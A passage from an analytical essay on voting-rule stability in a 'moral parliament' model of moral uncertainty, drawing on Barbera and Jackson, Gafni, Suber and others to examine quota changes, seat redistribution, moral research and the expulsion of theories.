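| 4 | 1.00% | 99.00% | the four conservatives |
| 5 | 1.14% | 98.95% | the six reformers |
| 6 | 6.62% | 95.30% | the six reformers |
| 7 | 97.17% | 4.71% | nobody |
| 8 | 99.00% | 1.06% | nobody |

A simple majority, which is six votes here, is not self-stable, because the reformers prefer a quota of 4 and have the six votes needed to adopt it. The four conservatives could then raise the quota to 8. At 7 or 8, neither group can change the quota alone. All ten delegates prefer 4 to any lower quota and 8 to any higher one, so only 7 and 8 are self-stable. Under either, the reformers lose at least 95 per cent of the time, although they hold six of the ten seats.

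Self-stability depends only on whether enough voters prefer some rival quota, and Barbera and Jackson do not model how a society arrives at a stable one. That omission matters here because lowering the quota from 6 to 4 would improve the reformers' success rate from 95.3 to 99 per cent, but would also let the conservatives raise the quota to 8 at the next vote. Reformers who saw this coming would stop at 5. They would still get their way 98.95 per cent of the time, and the conservatives' four votes would be too few to change the quota. A quota of 5 is not self-stable, but it could well last if delegates think two votes ahead.

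### A parliament that never settles

Some societies have no self-stable quota at all. Barbera and Jackson's second example has five voters. Three are swing voters, who are equally likely to favour or oppose change. A cautious voter favours change with probability 3/8, and a very cautious voter with probability 3/16. The same formula gives their chances of getting their way:

| Quota | Each swing voter | Cautious voter | Very cautious voter |
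|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.3% | 43.8% | 25.1% |
| 2 | 68.0% | 60.5% | 46.5% |
| 3 | 67.8% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| 4 | 57.0% | 68.4% | 82.4% |
| 5 | 50.9% | 63.4% | 82.1% |

All five voters prefer a quota of 2 to a quota of 1, and a quota of 4 to a quota of 5. At 4, everyone except the very cautious voter prefers 3, and four votes are enough to change it. At 3, the three swing voters prefer 2, and three votes are enough. At 2, the two cautious voters prefer 3, and two votes are enough, so the quota can move between 2 and 3 forever.

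The cycle depends on a very weak preference among the swing voters, who gain only about 0.2 percentage points when the quota falls from 3 to 2. When it goes back up, the cautious voter gains 11 points and the very cautious voter 25. If voting on the rules took time or trouble worth even half a point to each voter, the swing voters would keep simple majority.

Barbera and Jackson show that whenever a society has no self-stable quota, its mirror image, in which every *p* becomes 1 − *p*, has one. In this sense, the problem affects fewer than half of all possible societies. A society with only two kinds of voters, like the parliament of ten, always has at least one self-stable quota.

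One remedy is to forbid quotas below simple majority. In the parliament of five, the swing voters then have no better quota to propose than 3, so the parliament settles there. In the parliament of ten, the reformers can no longer lower the quota below 6, and simple majority becomes self-stable. Low quotas can also make a parliament go back and forth indefinitely, because if half the voters prefer one policy and half prefer another, each side has enough votes to reverse the other's last decision.

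When low quotas are forbidden, the median of the voters' preferred quotas is always self-stable, but it can be higher than a simple majority. If six of the ten delegates were conservatives and four were reformers, the conservatives would use their six votes to raise the quota from 6 to 7.

### A separate rule for amendments

The other remedy might save the lottery. Barbera and Jackson define a constitution as a pair of quotas (*s*, *S*), where *s* governs ordinary decisions and *S* governs changes to *s*. The constitution is self-stable if no other value of *s* would get the *S* votes needed to replace the current one. They give the example of the United States Senate, which uses majority rule for ordinary business but needs 67 of 100 votes to change its rules.

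Their fourth theorem states that every society has self-stable constitutions of two kinds:

- Simple majority decides ordinary questions, and amendments need unanimity.
- The median of the voters' preferred quotas decides ordinary questions, and amendments need a simple majority or more.

The first works because the larger group always wins under simple majority, which maximizes the sum of the voters' chances of getting their way. If a rival quota is better for one voter, it must therefore be worse for another, who will veto it. The second works because at most half the voters want to raise the median quota and at most half want to lower it, so neither group has a majority.

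The parliament of ten can keep simple majority without requiring unanimity for amendments. If ordinary motions need six votes and amendments need seven, the reformers are one vote short. But a quota of 4 is also self-stable if amendments need six votes, and so is a quota of 8 if amendments need seven. The reformers nearly always win with the quota of 4 and nearly always lose with the quota of 8. The same ten delegates could keep very different rules indefinitely, depending on which rules they started with.

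A two-thirds requirement is also popular, but it doesn't always protect simple majority. In Barbera and Jackson's third example, five of the 16 voters have *p* = 0.01 and eleven have *p* = 0.99. Simple majority sets the quota at nine votes. The eleven would prefer a quota of six, and they make up slightly more than two thirds of the voters, which is enough to lower it. Roughly speaking, the requirement protects simple majority only if at least a third of the voters do not want to raise the quota and at least a third do not want to lower it.

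In a moral parliament, the protection therefore depends on the agent's credences. A requirement of 67 votes stops bloc A when it has 60 seats, but would not stop it if the agent's credence in its theory rose to 70 per cent. Requiring unanimity would stop it even then, but would also let a single delegate in a hundred block any reform. That delegate might threaten to block even a reform that would help all the theories, to get a larger share of the gain.

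The parliament also needs a rule for changing *S*. The political scientist Randy Calvert pointed out to Barbera and Jackson that one could add a third rule for amending the pair, and so on. Their model in effect stops the regress by using *S* for all the higher questions too. Without such a provision, the protection is easy to get around. Suppose replacing the lottery takes 67 votes, but the parliament can change the number 67 by an ordinary lottery vote. A first proposes to reduce it to 60, which has a 60 per cent chance of passing. If that succeeds, A can abolish the lottery with its own votes. A has needed one extra motion, but its chance of success is still 60 per cent.

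### California's two-thirds rule

California had a gap of this kind in 2000. Local school bonds needed two thirds of the vote, but a simple majority in a statewide election could change that threshold. Education Week (2000) reported on 776 local school bond elections since 1986. A majority of voters had rejected only 6 per cent of the bonds, but another 40 per cent had failed despite winning more than half the vote.

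Proposition 26, an attempt to make the bonds easier to pass, failed early that year. In November, voters approved Proposition 39, which lowered the threshold to 55 per cent, subject to accountability requirements, according to the California State Treasurer's *Proposition 39 (2000), School Facilities Local Vote Act of 2000*. Barbera and Jackson report that it won 53.4 per cent of the vote, so it would have failed under either the old threshold or the new one.

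Barbera and Jackson call a two-thirds rule that half the voters can amend "inherently unstable". This seems too strong given their own theorem, because no majority will want to change the rule if the median voter's preferred quota is two thirds. California's voters have since declined several chances to move a threshold. In 2024 they rejected Proposition 5 by about 1.5 million votes (Daily Bruin, 2024). It would have lowered the threshold for approving local bonds for housing and infrastructure. In November 2026 they rejected Proposition 43, which would have raised the threshold for citizen-proposed local taxes that pay for specific services from a simple majority to two thirds (Yu, 2026, *Voters reject initiative to make it harder to raise local taxes*).

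On the same day, North Dakotans voted by about 56 to 44 per cent against requiring 60 per cent support for constitutional amendments (KFGO, *Voters reject higher bar to amend North Dakota’s constitution*, 2026). South Dakotans rejected a similar proposal. No ballot measure that passed in their state in the previous five years had won more than 60 per cent of the vote (DeCock, *Did any SD ballot issue pass by 60% in past 5 years?*, 2026). A simple-majority rule can evidently remain in place after a vote on replacing it when most voters are content with it.

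California's legislature also proposed a matching rule, under which an initiative that raises a vote threshold would have to reach the new threshold to pass. Ballotpedia's *California Vote Requirements for Initiatives Requiring Supermajority Votes Amendment (2026)* gives the example of an initiative proposing a 60 per cent requirement, which would need 60 per cent of the vote. The law firm Burke, Williams & Sorensen reports that a political deal in June 2026 removed the legislature's proposal from the ballot.

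The matching rule would change the outcome in Barbera and Jackson's examples. In the parliament of ten, the four conservatives could no longer raise the quota from 4 to 8, because they would need eight votes. In the parliament of five, the two cautious voters could no longer raise it from 2 to 3. The low quota in each parliament would then be self-stable. But since the rule restricts only increases, the reformers could still lower the quota from 6 to 4, where it would now stay.

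### Delegates who know their theories

The reformers want a threshold below a simple majority because any one of them might vote against a change the others support. If one does and no conservative supports the change, it gets five votes and fails. Delegates of the same moral theory would presumably not split like this.

Suppose the delegates know that they will vote on only one change, and that six of them favour it and four oppose it. Neither side then has enough votes to alter the outcome by moving the quota, as in Barbera and Jackson's argument about voters who already know what they want. This holds for every quota from 5 to 10, including simple majority, so all of them are now self-stable.

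Blocs have a similar effect even if the delegates are uncertain. Suppose the six reformers represent one theory, the four conservatives represent another, and each group votes as a bloc. Each bloc favours change with the same probability as before, independently of the other. At a quota of 6, the reformers' bloc decides every vote, so it has no reason to lower the quota, and simple majority is again self-stable.

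Barbera and Jackson warn that if votes are correlated, a voter may no longer have a single preferred quota. For example, suppose each of the two blocs is equally likely to favour or oppose a change. Under simple majority, the larger bloc decides everything, so the smaller bloc gets its way half the time. Under a quota of 4, the smaller bloc can pass a change alone, so it gets its way 75 per cent of the time. Under a quota of 7, it can block any change alone, which also gives it its way 75 per cent of the time. A minority theory could therefore reasonably support either a very low or a high quota, and oppose everything in between.

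A delegate's preferred quota also depends on the stakes. The earlier delegate, who favours change one time in ten and has two colleagues equally likely to vote either way, prefers a quota of 3 if the stakes are equal, as Barbera and Jackson assume. If getting a wanted change matters more than 4.5 times as much as blocking an unwanted one, the delegate prefers a quota of 2 to a quota of 3. Above 18 times, the best quota is 1. So a delegate whose theory seldom supports change, but implies that those few changes are extremely important, may want change to be easy. We can work this out on the theory's own scale, without comparing it with any other theory.

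According to Barbera and Jackson, each voter still has a single preferred quota when stakes differ in this way, but a society with two kinds of voters may no longer have a self-stable quota. Their fourth theorem also depends on equal stakes. Suppose three delegates each favour change half the time, and each values a wanted change at 3 and a blocked unwanted change at 1. Each expects 1.5 under simple majority and 1.625 if one vote is enough to pass a change. All three would vote for the lower quota, so simple majority would be replaced even if changing the quota required unanimity. Nothing is wrong with that outcome, since every delegate expects to gain.

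The usual efficiency argument for simple majority is also weaker in a moral parliament. Simple majority maximizes the total of the voters' chances of getting their way, but adding those chances together means treating a win for one theory as equal to a win for another, which is the kind of comparison a moral parliament is meant to avoid.

### Can an amendment rule amend itself?

To protect the lottery properly, the 67-vote requirement must also apply to any change to the requirement itself. A suitable clause might read, "67 delegates may change any rule of this parliament, including this one." Suppose 70 delegates then vote to raise the number to 80. The legal theorist Alf Ross argued in 1969 that a clause cannot authorise its own amendment in this way, even though it seems obvious that the number is now 80.

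Suber (1990) sets out the argument as a deduction in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*. The first premise is the existing rule, that any change with 67 votes is valid. The second is that a new rule has received those votes. The conclusion is that the new rule is valid, and under it a change with 67 votes is no longer valid. This contradicts the first premise, but the conclusion of a valid deduction can contradict its premises only if the premises already contradict each other.

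A natural reply is that the old rule lapses when the new one takes effect, so the two are never in force together. Ross answered that this prevents a conflict between two valid laws, but the argument still derives a rule from another rule that contradicts it. If we drop the old rule halfway through the deduction, nothing supports the conclusion.

Ross proposed an unstated higher rule that authorises changes to the amendment clause. This rule could never change, because no rule is above it and, on Ross's view, it cannot amend itself. Under his proposal, a moral parliament would have at least one permanent rule that no delegate had voted for.

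Suber largely accepts that self-amendment is contradictory but denies that this makes it invalid. By his count, 47 of the 50 American states have amended their amendment clauses using those same clauses, and lawyers do not find this controversial. He argues that a law is valid because the people and officials of a legal system accept it, whether or not one can deduce it from earlier law. If every law needed a higher and earlier law to authorize it, no legal system could have begun.

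Suber's reply seems even more convincing for a moral parliament than for a state. The parliament exists only because an agent has decided to follow its procedure. If the agent treats 80 as the new requirement after the vote, nothing else seems necessary.

An agent who still finds the contradiction troubling could use what Suber calls the see-saw method. The parliament would have two amendment clauses, each of which can change the other but not itself. The delegates could revise both by using them in turn. But they would need to make both clauses equally strict, because otherwise a bloc could use the weaker one to relax the stronger.

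Bloc B might go beyond a 67-vote requirement and propose a clause that makes the lottery permanent and forbids any change to the clause itself. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished two kinds of unlimited power that a parliament could have. A parliament with continuing power can do anything at any time except limit its own future power, so B's clause would never take effect. A parliament with self-embracing power can limit itself for good, so the clause would bind it from then on. British lawyers have debated a similar question, whether Parliament could irrevocably abolish the House of Lords.

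Suber rejects the choice between these two. In his view, a clause that forbids its own repeal may last forever, but only if people keep accepting it. A later generation can decide that the earlier one had no right to bind it, and then repeal the clause.

In a moral parliament, the agent's later self corresponds to the later generation. An agent who adopts B's clause today may become more confident in A's theory and decide that the old vote no longer counts. This is logically possible, so B has to estimate how likely the agent is to honour the clause. Suppose B gets 0.8 from the compromise if the agent honours the clause, and nothing if the agent abandons it and lets A decide everything. B expects 0.4 from a mutual takeover. The "permanent" clause is therefore better for B than a mutual takeover only if the agent is more likely than not to honour it.

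## A proposal to redistribute seats

Delegates who lack the 67 votes to change the voting rule may try to redistribute the seats instead. This is stranger than it would be in a real legislature, because seats in a moral parliament are supposed to match the agent's credences.

### Voting on what to believe

Suppose a theory has 25 of the 100 seats because the agent thinks it 25 per cent likely to be true, and the other delegates vote to take those seats for themselves. If the agent still thinks the theory 25 per cent likely afterwards, the seats no longer match the agent's beliefs. If that probability falls to zero along with the seats, the parliament has voted to change the agent's beliefs.

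The agent should not change its credences because of the vote. A vote is evidence about a moral theory only if the delegates would tend to vote differently depending on whether the theory was true, and a theory's delegates will vote to give it more seats either way. If software overwrote the credences anyway, the damage might be permanent. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the old credence by a factor that depends on the new evidence, so a credence of zero stays at zero whatever the agent learns.

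MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether a theory of moral uncertainty should use the credences an agent actually has or the ones it ought to have. If seats follow the credences it ought to have, a vote can't move them, because a vote adds no evidence. If seats follow its actual credences, a vote can move them whenever the agent changes its credences to comply, however unreasonable that is. Either way, delegates who respect the link between seats and beliefs can properly vote only to correct a miscount or to have the agent look for new evidence.

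Misreporting permits far more, since the delegates can adopt any distribution that gets enough votes. It is at least reversible, because the agent still has its credences and can restore the seats to match. But it gives up one of the model's main attractions, that power depends on credence alone.

### Three blocs and a majority vote

Suppose blocs A, B and C have 40, 35 and 25 seats, in line with the agent's credences. The parliament divides the agent's budget in proportion to seats, and a motion to move seats needs 51 votes. The list of members is fixed, so a bloc that loses all its seats can still get them back. Each bloc wants the largest share it can keep.

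Any two blocs have enough votes to take the third's seats. A and B could take C's 25 seats, but they would have to agree on how to divide them. If A ended up with 55 seats and B with 45, A could take B's seats at the next sitting on its own. Each bloc can foresee this risk, so neither will accept a split that gives the other more than 50 seats. They can therefore divide all 100 seats only by taking 50 each. Both blocs gain, and the result is stable because any further change needs both their votes and neither will agree to lose seats.

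A distribution of 50/25/25 is stable too. B and C together have 50 votes, one short of a majority, so nothing can pass without A. A could gain seats only by going above 50, which the other two would refuse. A could help B take C's seats, but A would gain no seats by doing so. B would gain 25, though, and could promise to spend some of the money on A's projects in return for A's vote, so this distribution is less secure than 50/50/0.

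The credences do not determine which pair forms. Any two blocs can take 50 seats each, so A does as well with C as with B. B and C could just as easily combine and leave no seats for A, the theory the agent finds most credible. If the three pairs are equally likely, each bloc gets about 33 seats on average, so A loses nearly seven and C gains more than eight, although the agent has learned nothing about either theory.

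With 101 seats instead of 100, two blocs can't divide all the seats equally, so one would have a majority. They can avoid this by leaving the third bloc one seat, for a split of 50/50/1. That seat brings in very little money, but its delegate would decide any vote on which the two large blocs disagreed.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin use the same kind of backward reasoning in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006) but reach the opposite conclusion about pairs. In their main model, a winning coalition can eliminate outsiders but cannot change its own members' power. If A and B eliminated C, A would have 40 of the remaining 75 seats and could then eliminate B, so B refuses to join. The other pairs face the same problem, so all three blocs survive. Under majority rule, a pair can last only if its members have exactly equal power. That would be rare if power were fixed, but delegates who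 can redistribute seats can give themselves equal shares.

More power can be a disadvantage in their model. In one example, four people have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The three weaker people have a combined power of 12, which is enough to eliminate the strongest. They can trust one another afterwards because no two of them could safely eliminate the third. In another example, the strongest of five people is in the winning coalition if their power is 21, but not if it is 40. Similarly, a moral theory could lose influence because the agent became more confident in it.

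### When seats matter only in votes

A and B gain from taking seats from C because each seat brings a share of the budget. They may gain nothing if seats matter only in yes-or-no votes. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) analyses rules for such votes, mainly for blockchain organisations, where members vote through software and some have more voting power than others. To apply its results to a moral parliament, we have to treat each bloc as a single voter.

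As in Barbera and Jackson's model, voters value a rule by how often they expect to get their way, but the rules need not count all votes equally. Gafni's term for a self-stable rule is "self-maintaining". If each bloc is equally likely to favour or oppose a motion, independently of the others, and motions need 51 votes, the blocs get their way this often:

| Seats of A, B and C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
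| 40, 35, 25 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 50, 50, 0 | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 50, 25, 25 | 87.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 100, 0, 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

With seats split 40/35/25, any two blocs can pass a motion, so C has as much power as A despite its lower credence. A and B have no reason to strip C of its seats, since they would get their way as often as before. A 50/25/25 split is now more secure than it was when seats brought money, because if A helped B take C's seats, A would get its way 75 per cent of the time instead of 87.5.

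Whether a rule is self-maintaining also depends on what voters expect to vote about. Gafni considers three assumptions:

- Under the optimistic assumption, a rule passes the test if it would survive under at least one forecast of future decisions that all the voters share.
- Under the pessimistic assumption, it must survive under every shared forecast.
- Under the independent assumption, voters decide separately and all have the same chance of favouring a motion. Gafni concentrates on the case where this chance is one half.

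There are also two ways to treat ties. Voters who are indifferent between two rules may always vote to keep the existing one, or they may vote either way.

Under a weighted majority rule, voters have different numbers of votes, and a motion passes only if it gets more than a set share of them, which must be at least half. The optimistic test excludes no such rule. If everyone expects a single decision, those who will lose it again have too few votes to change the rule.

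At the other extreme, suppose voters are independent, equally likely to favour or oppose a motion, and may vote either way when indifferent. Gafni proves that dictatorship is then the only rule that survives, among all rules where extra support never defeats a motion and a unanimous vote always decides. The three blocs show why majority rule fails. Suppose a rival rule lets either A or B pass a motion alone. A would gain when only A favours a motion and lose out when only B does. These cases are equally likely, so A is indifferent between the rules. The same is true of B, so both might vote for the rival.

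That theorem allows some peculiar rival rules, including ones that let two opposed groups each pass their own motions. If the rivals are limited to weighted majority rules, at least one other rule passes the same test. Under that rule, one voter has a veto but needs the support of any one other voter to pass a motion, as in a parliament with seats split 50/25/25.

The most useful result for a moral parliament assumes that forecasts are pessimistic and that ties favour the existing rule. A minimal winning coalition is a group that can pass a motion but couldn't if any member left. Gafni proves that, under these assumptions, a weighted majority rule is self-maintaining exactly when every minimal winning coalition has at most two members. Either one voter decides everything, or any two of a fixed group of three can decide, or one voter has a veto and needs the support of one other voter from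 a given list. All four distributions in the table meet this condition.

Two voters who always win when they agree cannot both gain from a new rule. It could only make them lose decisions on which they agree, or change decisions on which they disagree, where one gains what the other loses. In a larger coalition that always wins when its members agree, every member can gain. Suppose four blocs have 25 seats each, so a motion needs the votes of three. Three of the blocs expect three equally likely motions, each supported by a different pair of them, and the fourth bloc opposes everything. All the motions fail, so each of the three blocs gets its way a third of the time. With their 75 votes, the three could pass a proposal to divide the fourth bloc's seats among themselves. Any two of them could then pass a motion, and each would get its way two thirds of the time.

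Gafni's assumption of shared forecasts suits a moral parliament well. The delegates disagree about values but belong to one agent, so they presumably have the same factual beliefs about what it will have to decide. The assumption of independent votes is much less plausible, since delegates for related theories will often vote the same way. The pessimistic test is too strict for an agent with one settled forecast, though a parliament meant to last for years would have to survive many changes in what the agent expects.

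Azrieli and Kim (2016), in *On the self-(in)stability of weighted majority rules*, had already found that very few weighted majority rules are self-stable. According to Gafni, their list of stable rules is the same, although they assume that voters are independent and allow a wider range of rivals, including random rules. The agreement between two different models is stronger evidence than either result alone. Hermida-Rivera's *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* (2025) uses a stricter test. It assumes that voters want only power and will replace a rule if some winning coalition has at least one member who gains and none who loses, because those who gain could compensate the rest. Every rule that passes this test gives at least one voter a veto, which excludes 40/35/25.

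### Looking further ahead

These results assume that voters consider only the next change. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) emphasises that a current decision also determines future rules and who will have power under them. Gafni therefore asks which rules would last if voters looked further ahead, and finds that these include some rules the ordinary test rejects.

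In one example, a parliament has four blocs. W and X have 33 seats each, and Y and Z have 17 each. If each bloc votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way, W and X get their way 75 per cent of the time, and Y and Z 62.5 per cent. W, Y and Z could vote to change the seats to 38 for W, 12 for X and 25 each for Y and Z. W's success rate would rise to about 81 per cent and Y's and Z's to about 69 per cent, while X's would fall to about 56 per cent. But X, Y and Z would then have 62 votes. They could take all of W's seats and share power equally, which would give each of them a 75 per cent success rate and leave W with 50 per cent. If W foresees this, it will vote against the first change.

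Gafni checked every weighted majority rule for three, four and five voters under these assumptions, with ties favouring the existing rule. With three voters, looking ahead doesn't make any additional rules last. With four, 30 of the 80 rules pass the ordinary test and another ten last because voters look ahead. With five, 80 of the 1,683 rules pass and another 86 last because voters look ahead. Some of the additional rules are also fairer. In the four-bloc parliament, the least successful blocs get their way 62.5 per cent of the time, more than the least successful voter does under any four-voter rule that passes the ordinary test.

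A separate amendment rule can also help, though a two-thirds requirement may protect the wrong blocs. If moving seats takes 67 votes in the example where A, B and C divide a budget, only A and B have enough votes together, so only C can lose seats without agreeing to it. The limit of 50 also disappears, because a bloc now needs 67 seats to take over alone. A and B could agree on any split of all 100 seats from 41/59 to 64/36. *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* likewise finds that simple majority is not secure if two thirds of the voters can amend it.

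Requiring unanimity does protect C. Gafni proves that if all voters must agree to replace a weighted majority rule, the rule survives the pessimistic test as long as every possible division of the voters has exactly one winning side. Majority voting with 40/35/25 seats meets this condition. But no amendment rule can protect an ordinary rule that is too strict. If ordinary motions needed 80 votes, they would pass only with the support of all three blocs. Suppose the blocs expected three equally likely motions, each supported by a different pair. Each bloc would get its way a third of the time under the 80-vote rule and two thirds of the time under simple majority, so all three would vote to switch to simple majority.

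Gafni has a more practical doubt about separate amendment rules. Ordinary votes control budgets, appointments and emergencies, and whoever controls those may be able to make the higher rule ineffective. A moral parliament has a similar problem, because an ordinary vote can decide what the agent studies, and what it learns can change its credences and therefore the distribution of seats.

### Would delegates pay for moral research?

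MacAskill and colleagues define moral information as anything that should make an agent revise its credence in some fundamental moral claim. It includes experiences and intuitions as well as arguments. Unlike a vote, such information is a legitimate reason to redistribute seats.

Suppose the agent has 0.4 credence in A's theory and can study a question that bears on it. The study has a 0.8 chance of a positive result if the theory is true and a 0.2 chance if it is false. The overall chance of a positive result is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. By Bayes' theorem, a positive result would raise the agent's credence to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73, and a negative result would lower it to 0.08/0.56, or about 0.14. The average of these two credences, weighted by the chance of each result, is still 0.4. This is true of any study by a rational agent, because an agent that expected its credence to rise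 on average should have raised it already.

A's delegates, however, might expect a positive result 80 per cent of the time, because they are certain that their theory is true. They would forecast the agent's later credence in their theory as 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.14, or about 0.61. Delegates who are certain that A's theory is false would forecast about 0.26, which would raise the other theories' combined share from 60 seats to 74. Both sides would expect to gain seats, so both would vote for the study.

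This happens whenever the delegates agree on how reliable a study is. Given that a theory is true, its expected later credence equals its present credence plus the variance of the later credence divided by the present credence. Here that is 0.4 + 0.084/0.4, or 0.61. The variance can't be negative, so a delegate never expects its theory to lose seats because of an honestly run study. But if delegates use the agent's forecast instead of their own, they expect no change on average and will oppose any study that costs money.

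Majority rule can make the other delegates oppose even a free study. Suppose A has 40 seats, B has 35 and C has 25, the study is neutral between B's and C's theories, and any bloc with more than 50 seats takes the whole budget. A positive result would give A 73 seats and the whole budget. A negative result would leave A, B and C with about 14, 50 and 36 seats. Under the agent's forecast, B expects 28 per cent of the budget and C expects 20 per cent. Both shares are less than they have now, and together they have enough votes to block the study. If B and C are certain that A is wrong, they expect about 40 and 29 per cent and should support the study.

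In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) expects more conflict. Plant models the agent as a set of sub-agents, each certain of one theory. Each sub-agent's share of the agent's resources equals the agent's credence in that theory. In one example, a philanthropist has 40 per cent credence in a theory that favours AI safety and 60 per cent in one that favours poverty relief, and suspects that more study would lead to 50 per cent in each. Plant concludes that one sub-agent would be wholly against studying and the other wholly for it. On these figures, the poverty sub-agent would lose resources, although Plant says the AI safety sub-agent would.

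A rational philanthropist who expects to end up at 50 per cent on average must already be at 50 per cent. The example makes more sense if 50 per cent is only the most likely result. An 80 per cent chance of rising to 50 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of falling to zero would average 40 per cent. Even then, sub-agents who are certain of their theories should disagree about these chances, and each may expect the study to favour its own theory.

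Plant also asks how the conflict would unfold. The opponents might overpower the others and stop the study, or each sub-agent might use its own share of the agent's time, so that one studies while the other continues its work. Separate shares would not really end the conflict, since the study's results would change both sub-agents' resources.

Plant's other worry seems more serious. If every sub-agent is already certain, it is hard to see how the agent can value learning the truth. An example from MacAskill and colleagues shows how much learning the truth can matter. A foundation has $10 million to give away. A malaria charity would produce benefits worth 100,000 years of healthy life. A campaign for cage-free eggs would produce benefits worth 3.8 million years if hens' living conditions matter enough, but the foundation's leader has only 1 per cent credence that they do and 99 per cent credence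 that they don't matter at all. The campaign's expected value is therefore 38,000 years, so the leader chooses the malaria charity.

Perfect moral information has a 1 per cent chance of changing this decision, which would gain 3.7 million years of healthy life. Its expected value is therefore 37,000 years, which would cost $3.7 million to produce through the malaria charity. If the total budget is fixed at $10 million, the leader should be willing to spend up to 27 per cent of it on perfect information. If the $10 million for grants is kept separate, research that is right 90 per cent of the time is worth about $2.3 million, and research that is right 75 per cent of the time is worth about $300,000. At 70 per cent, research is worth nothing because no result would change the decision.

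Suppose this foundation has a parliament of 100 delegates, each controlling an equal share of the budget. Ninety-nine are certain that hens' conditions do not matter, and one is certain that they do. The 99 control $9.9 million. They expect perfect research to prove them right and give them all the money that remains, so they would accept a cost of up to $100,000, which is 1 per cent of the budget instead of 27. The other delegate would support the research at almost any price but has only one vote. Delegates can therefore agree to fund research and still spend far too little on it, because the majority sees no value in the chance of discovering that it is wrong.

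Plant suggests adding undecided sub-agents, who would value moral information because it would help them form a view. This could raise the budget for research, but the undecided sub-agents would still need a way to vote in the meantime. If they averaged over the theories, they would be maximising expected choiceworthiness, the method the parliament was meant to replace. They would also need seats, but the agent's credences in the theories already account for all 100.

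Delegates may care which questions the agent studies as well as how much it spends. Patrick Kaczmarek suggested to Plant that sub-agents would look for non-moral information that could persuade the others to support their existing priorities. They could also choose biased moral research. Suppose A's delegates pick a reading list that gives a positive result 95 per cent of the time if their theory is true and 60 per cent if it is false, while the agent still assumes rates of 80 and 20 per cent. The agent's credence in A's theory would rise from 0.4 to an average of about 0.58. Even if the theory is false, it would rise to an average of about 0.49.

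An agent that knew the true rates would correct for them, and the average would return to 0.4. Without that correction, a bloc that cannot get 67 votes for more seats could gain the seats through an ordinary vote on what to read. A clause protecting the seats would have to cover the choice of evidence too, and it would be hard to write because almost any experience might turn out to be moral information.

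## A proposal to admit or expel a moral theory

A bloc could also try to expel a rival theory. Suppose the parliament decides everything by proportional chances voting, theory C has 10 of the 100 seats, and the other 90 delegates vote to expel it. The motion has a 90 per cent chance of passing. If it fails, they can propose it again, so C has a 10 per cent chance of surviving one vote and a 1 per cent chance of surviving two.

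With ten seats, C has about a 65 per cent chance of winning at least one of ten separate policy decisions, even if it never makes a deal. But losing a single vote on its expulsion would remove C from the parliament, and it would then have no delegates to propose its return.

Majority rule wouldn't save C from 90 united opponents either, since they would expel it at the first attempt. The lottery is more dangerous to C than majority rule when its opponents are a minority. If only 30 delegates want C to go, majority rule keeps it in the parliament indefinitely, but under the lottery it has less than a 3 per cent chance of surviving ten attempts. Even a theory with 60 seats faces a 40 per cent chance of expulsion under the lottery each time the other 40 delegates try to remove it.

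### What would make the others keep it?

C's delegates can best avoid expulsion by being useful to another theory's delegates. Suppose A and B have 45 seats each, C has 10, and the parliament expects twenty equally important questions. C's delegates care about only one question, so they promise A's delegates their votes on the other nineteen in return for support on that one. A's delegates then have a 55 per cent chance of winning each of the nineteen and expect to win 10.45 questions, even if we count the twentieth as a total loss. If C left, they would have half the remaining seats and expect to win only 10, so they will vote to keep C.

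Under majority rule, that is enough to save C, because the motion to expel it gets only B's 45 votes. Under the lottery, those votes still give the motion a 45 per cent chance at every sitting, so C would have to be useful to every bloc to be safe.

Fear of being expelled next deters theories from expelling others less under the lottery than under majority rule. Suppose A has 50 seats, B has 40 and C has 10. Under majority rule, B would be foolish to help expel C, because A would then have about 56 per cent of the seats and could expel B. Under the lottery, A already has a 50 per cent chance of expelling B at any sitting, and expelling C would raise that chance only to about 56 per cent.

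Delegates might also protect small theories as insurance, in case the agent's credence in their own theory falls. But delegates who are certain of their theory expect the evidence to favour it, so they will probably undervalue this insurance.

A stricter amendment rule protects a theory with few seats from expulsion only if the rule is very strict. If 90 members oppose C, they can still expel it under a 67-vote requirement. C could block its own expulsion only if the rule required at least 91 votes, and a theory with a single seat could do so only if the rule required unanimity.

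Another approach is to remove the incentive to expel a theory. The parliament could keep C's ten tickets in the lottery after C leaves, and keep the status quo if one of them is drawn. The other delegates would still have only a 90 per cent chance of getting their way. If they dislike the status quo as much as C's favourite policy, they gain nothing from the expulsion and lose any concessions C would have made. The parliament would have to protect this rule too, or the other 90 delegates could repeal it before expelling C.

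### A newcomer with a tenth of the seats

Suppose the agent comes across a new moral theory and gives it 10 per cent credence. If the argument for the new theory implies nothing about the relative merits of the old ones, it seems natural to reduce the credence in each of those by a tenth. This can leave a bloc with half a delegate, but Newberry and Ord point out that a larger parliament can avoid fractions, so this example uses 1,000 seats.

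If a new theory takes 10 per cent of the seats in a 1,000-seat parliament and the existing blocs shrink in proportion, a bloc with 600 seats falls to 540 and keeps its majority, while one with 550 falls to 495 and loses it. Under majority rule, the second bloc has the votes to refuse and a strong reason to do so. A bloc needs more than about 55.6 per cent of the seats to keep its majority after admitting the theory. If the newcomer took only 9 per cent, the bloc with 55 per cent could admit it and still hold just over half. A small disagreement about how plausible the new theory is could therefore decide who controls the agent.

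The opposing bloc, with 45 per cent, may vote to admit the new theory even if it detests it. Its own share would fall to 40.5 per cent, but its rival would lose its majority. The lottery has no majority threshold, so admission would reduce every existing bloc's chance of winning by a tenth. This gives all of them a mild reason to refuse, unless the newcomer makes better compromises possible.

Proportional shrinking is less natural if the newcomer resembles an existing theory. If the newcomer were a refinement of the largest bloc's theory, most of its credence would probably come from that bloc. If the bloc fell from 55 to 45 per cent and the newcomer nearly always voted with it, few votes would turn out differently.

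### Voting on who may vote

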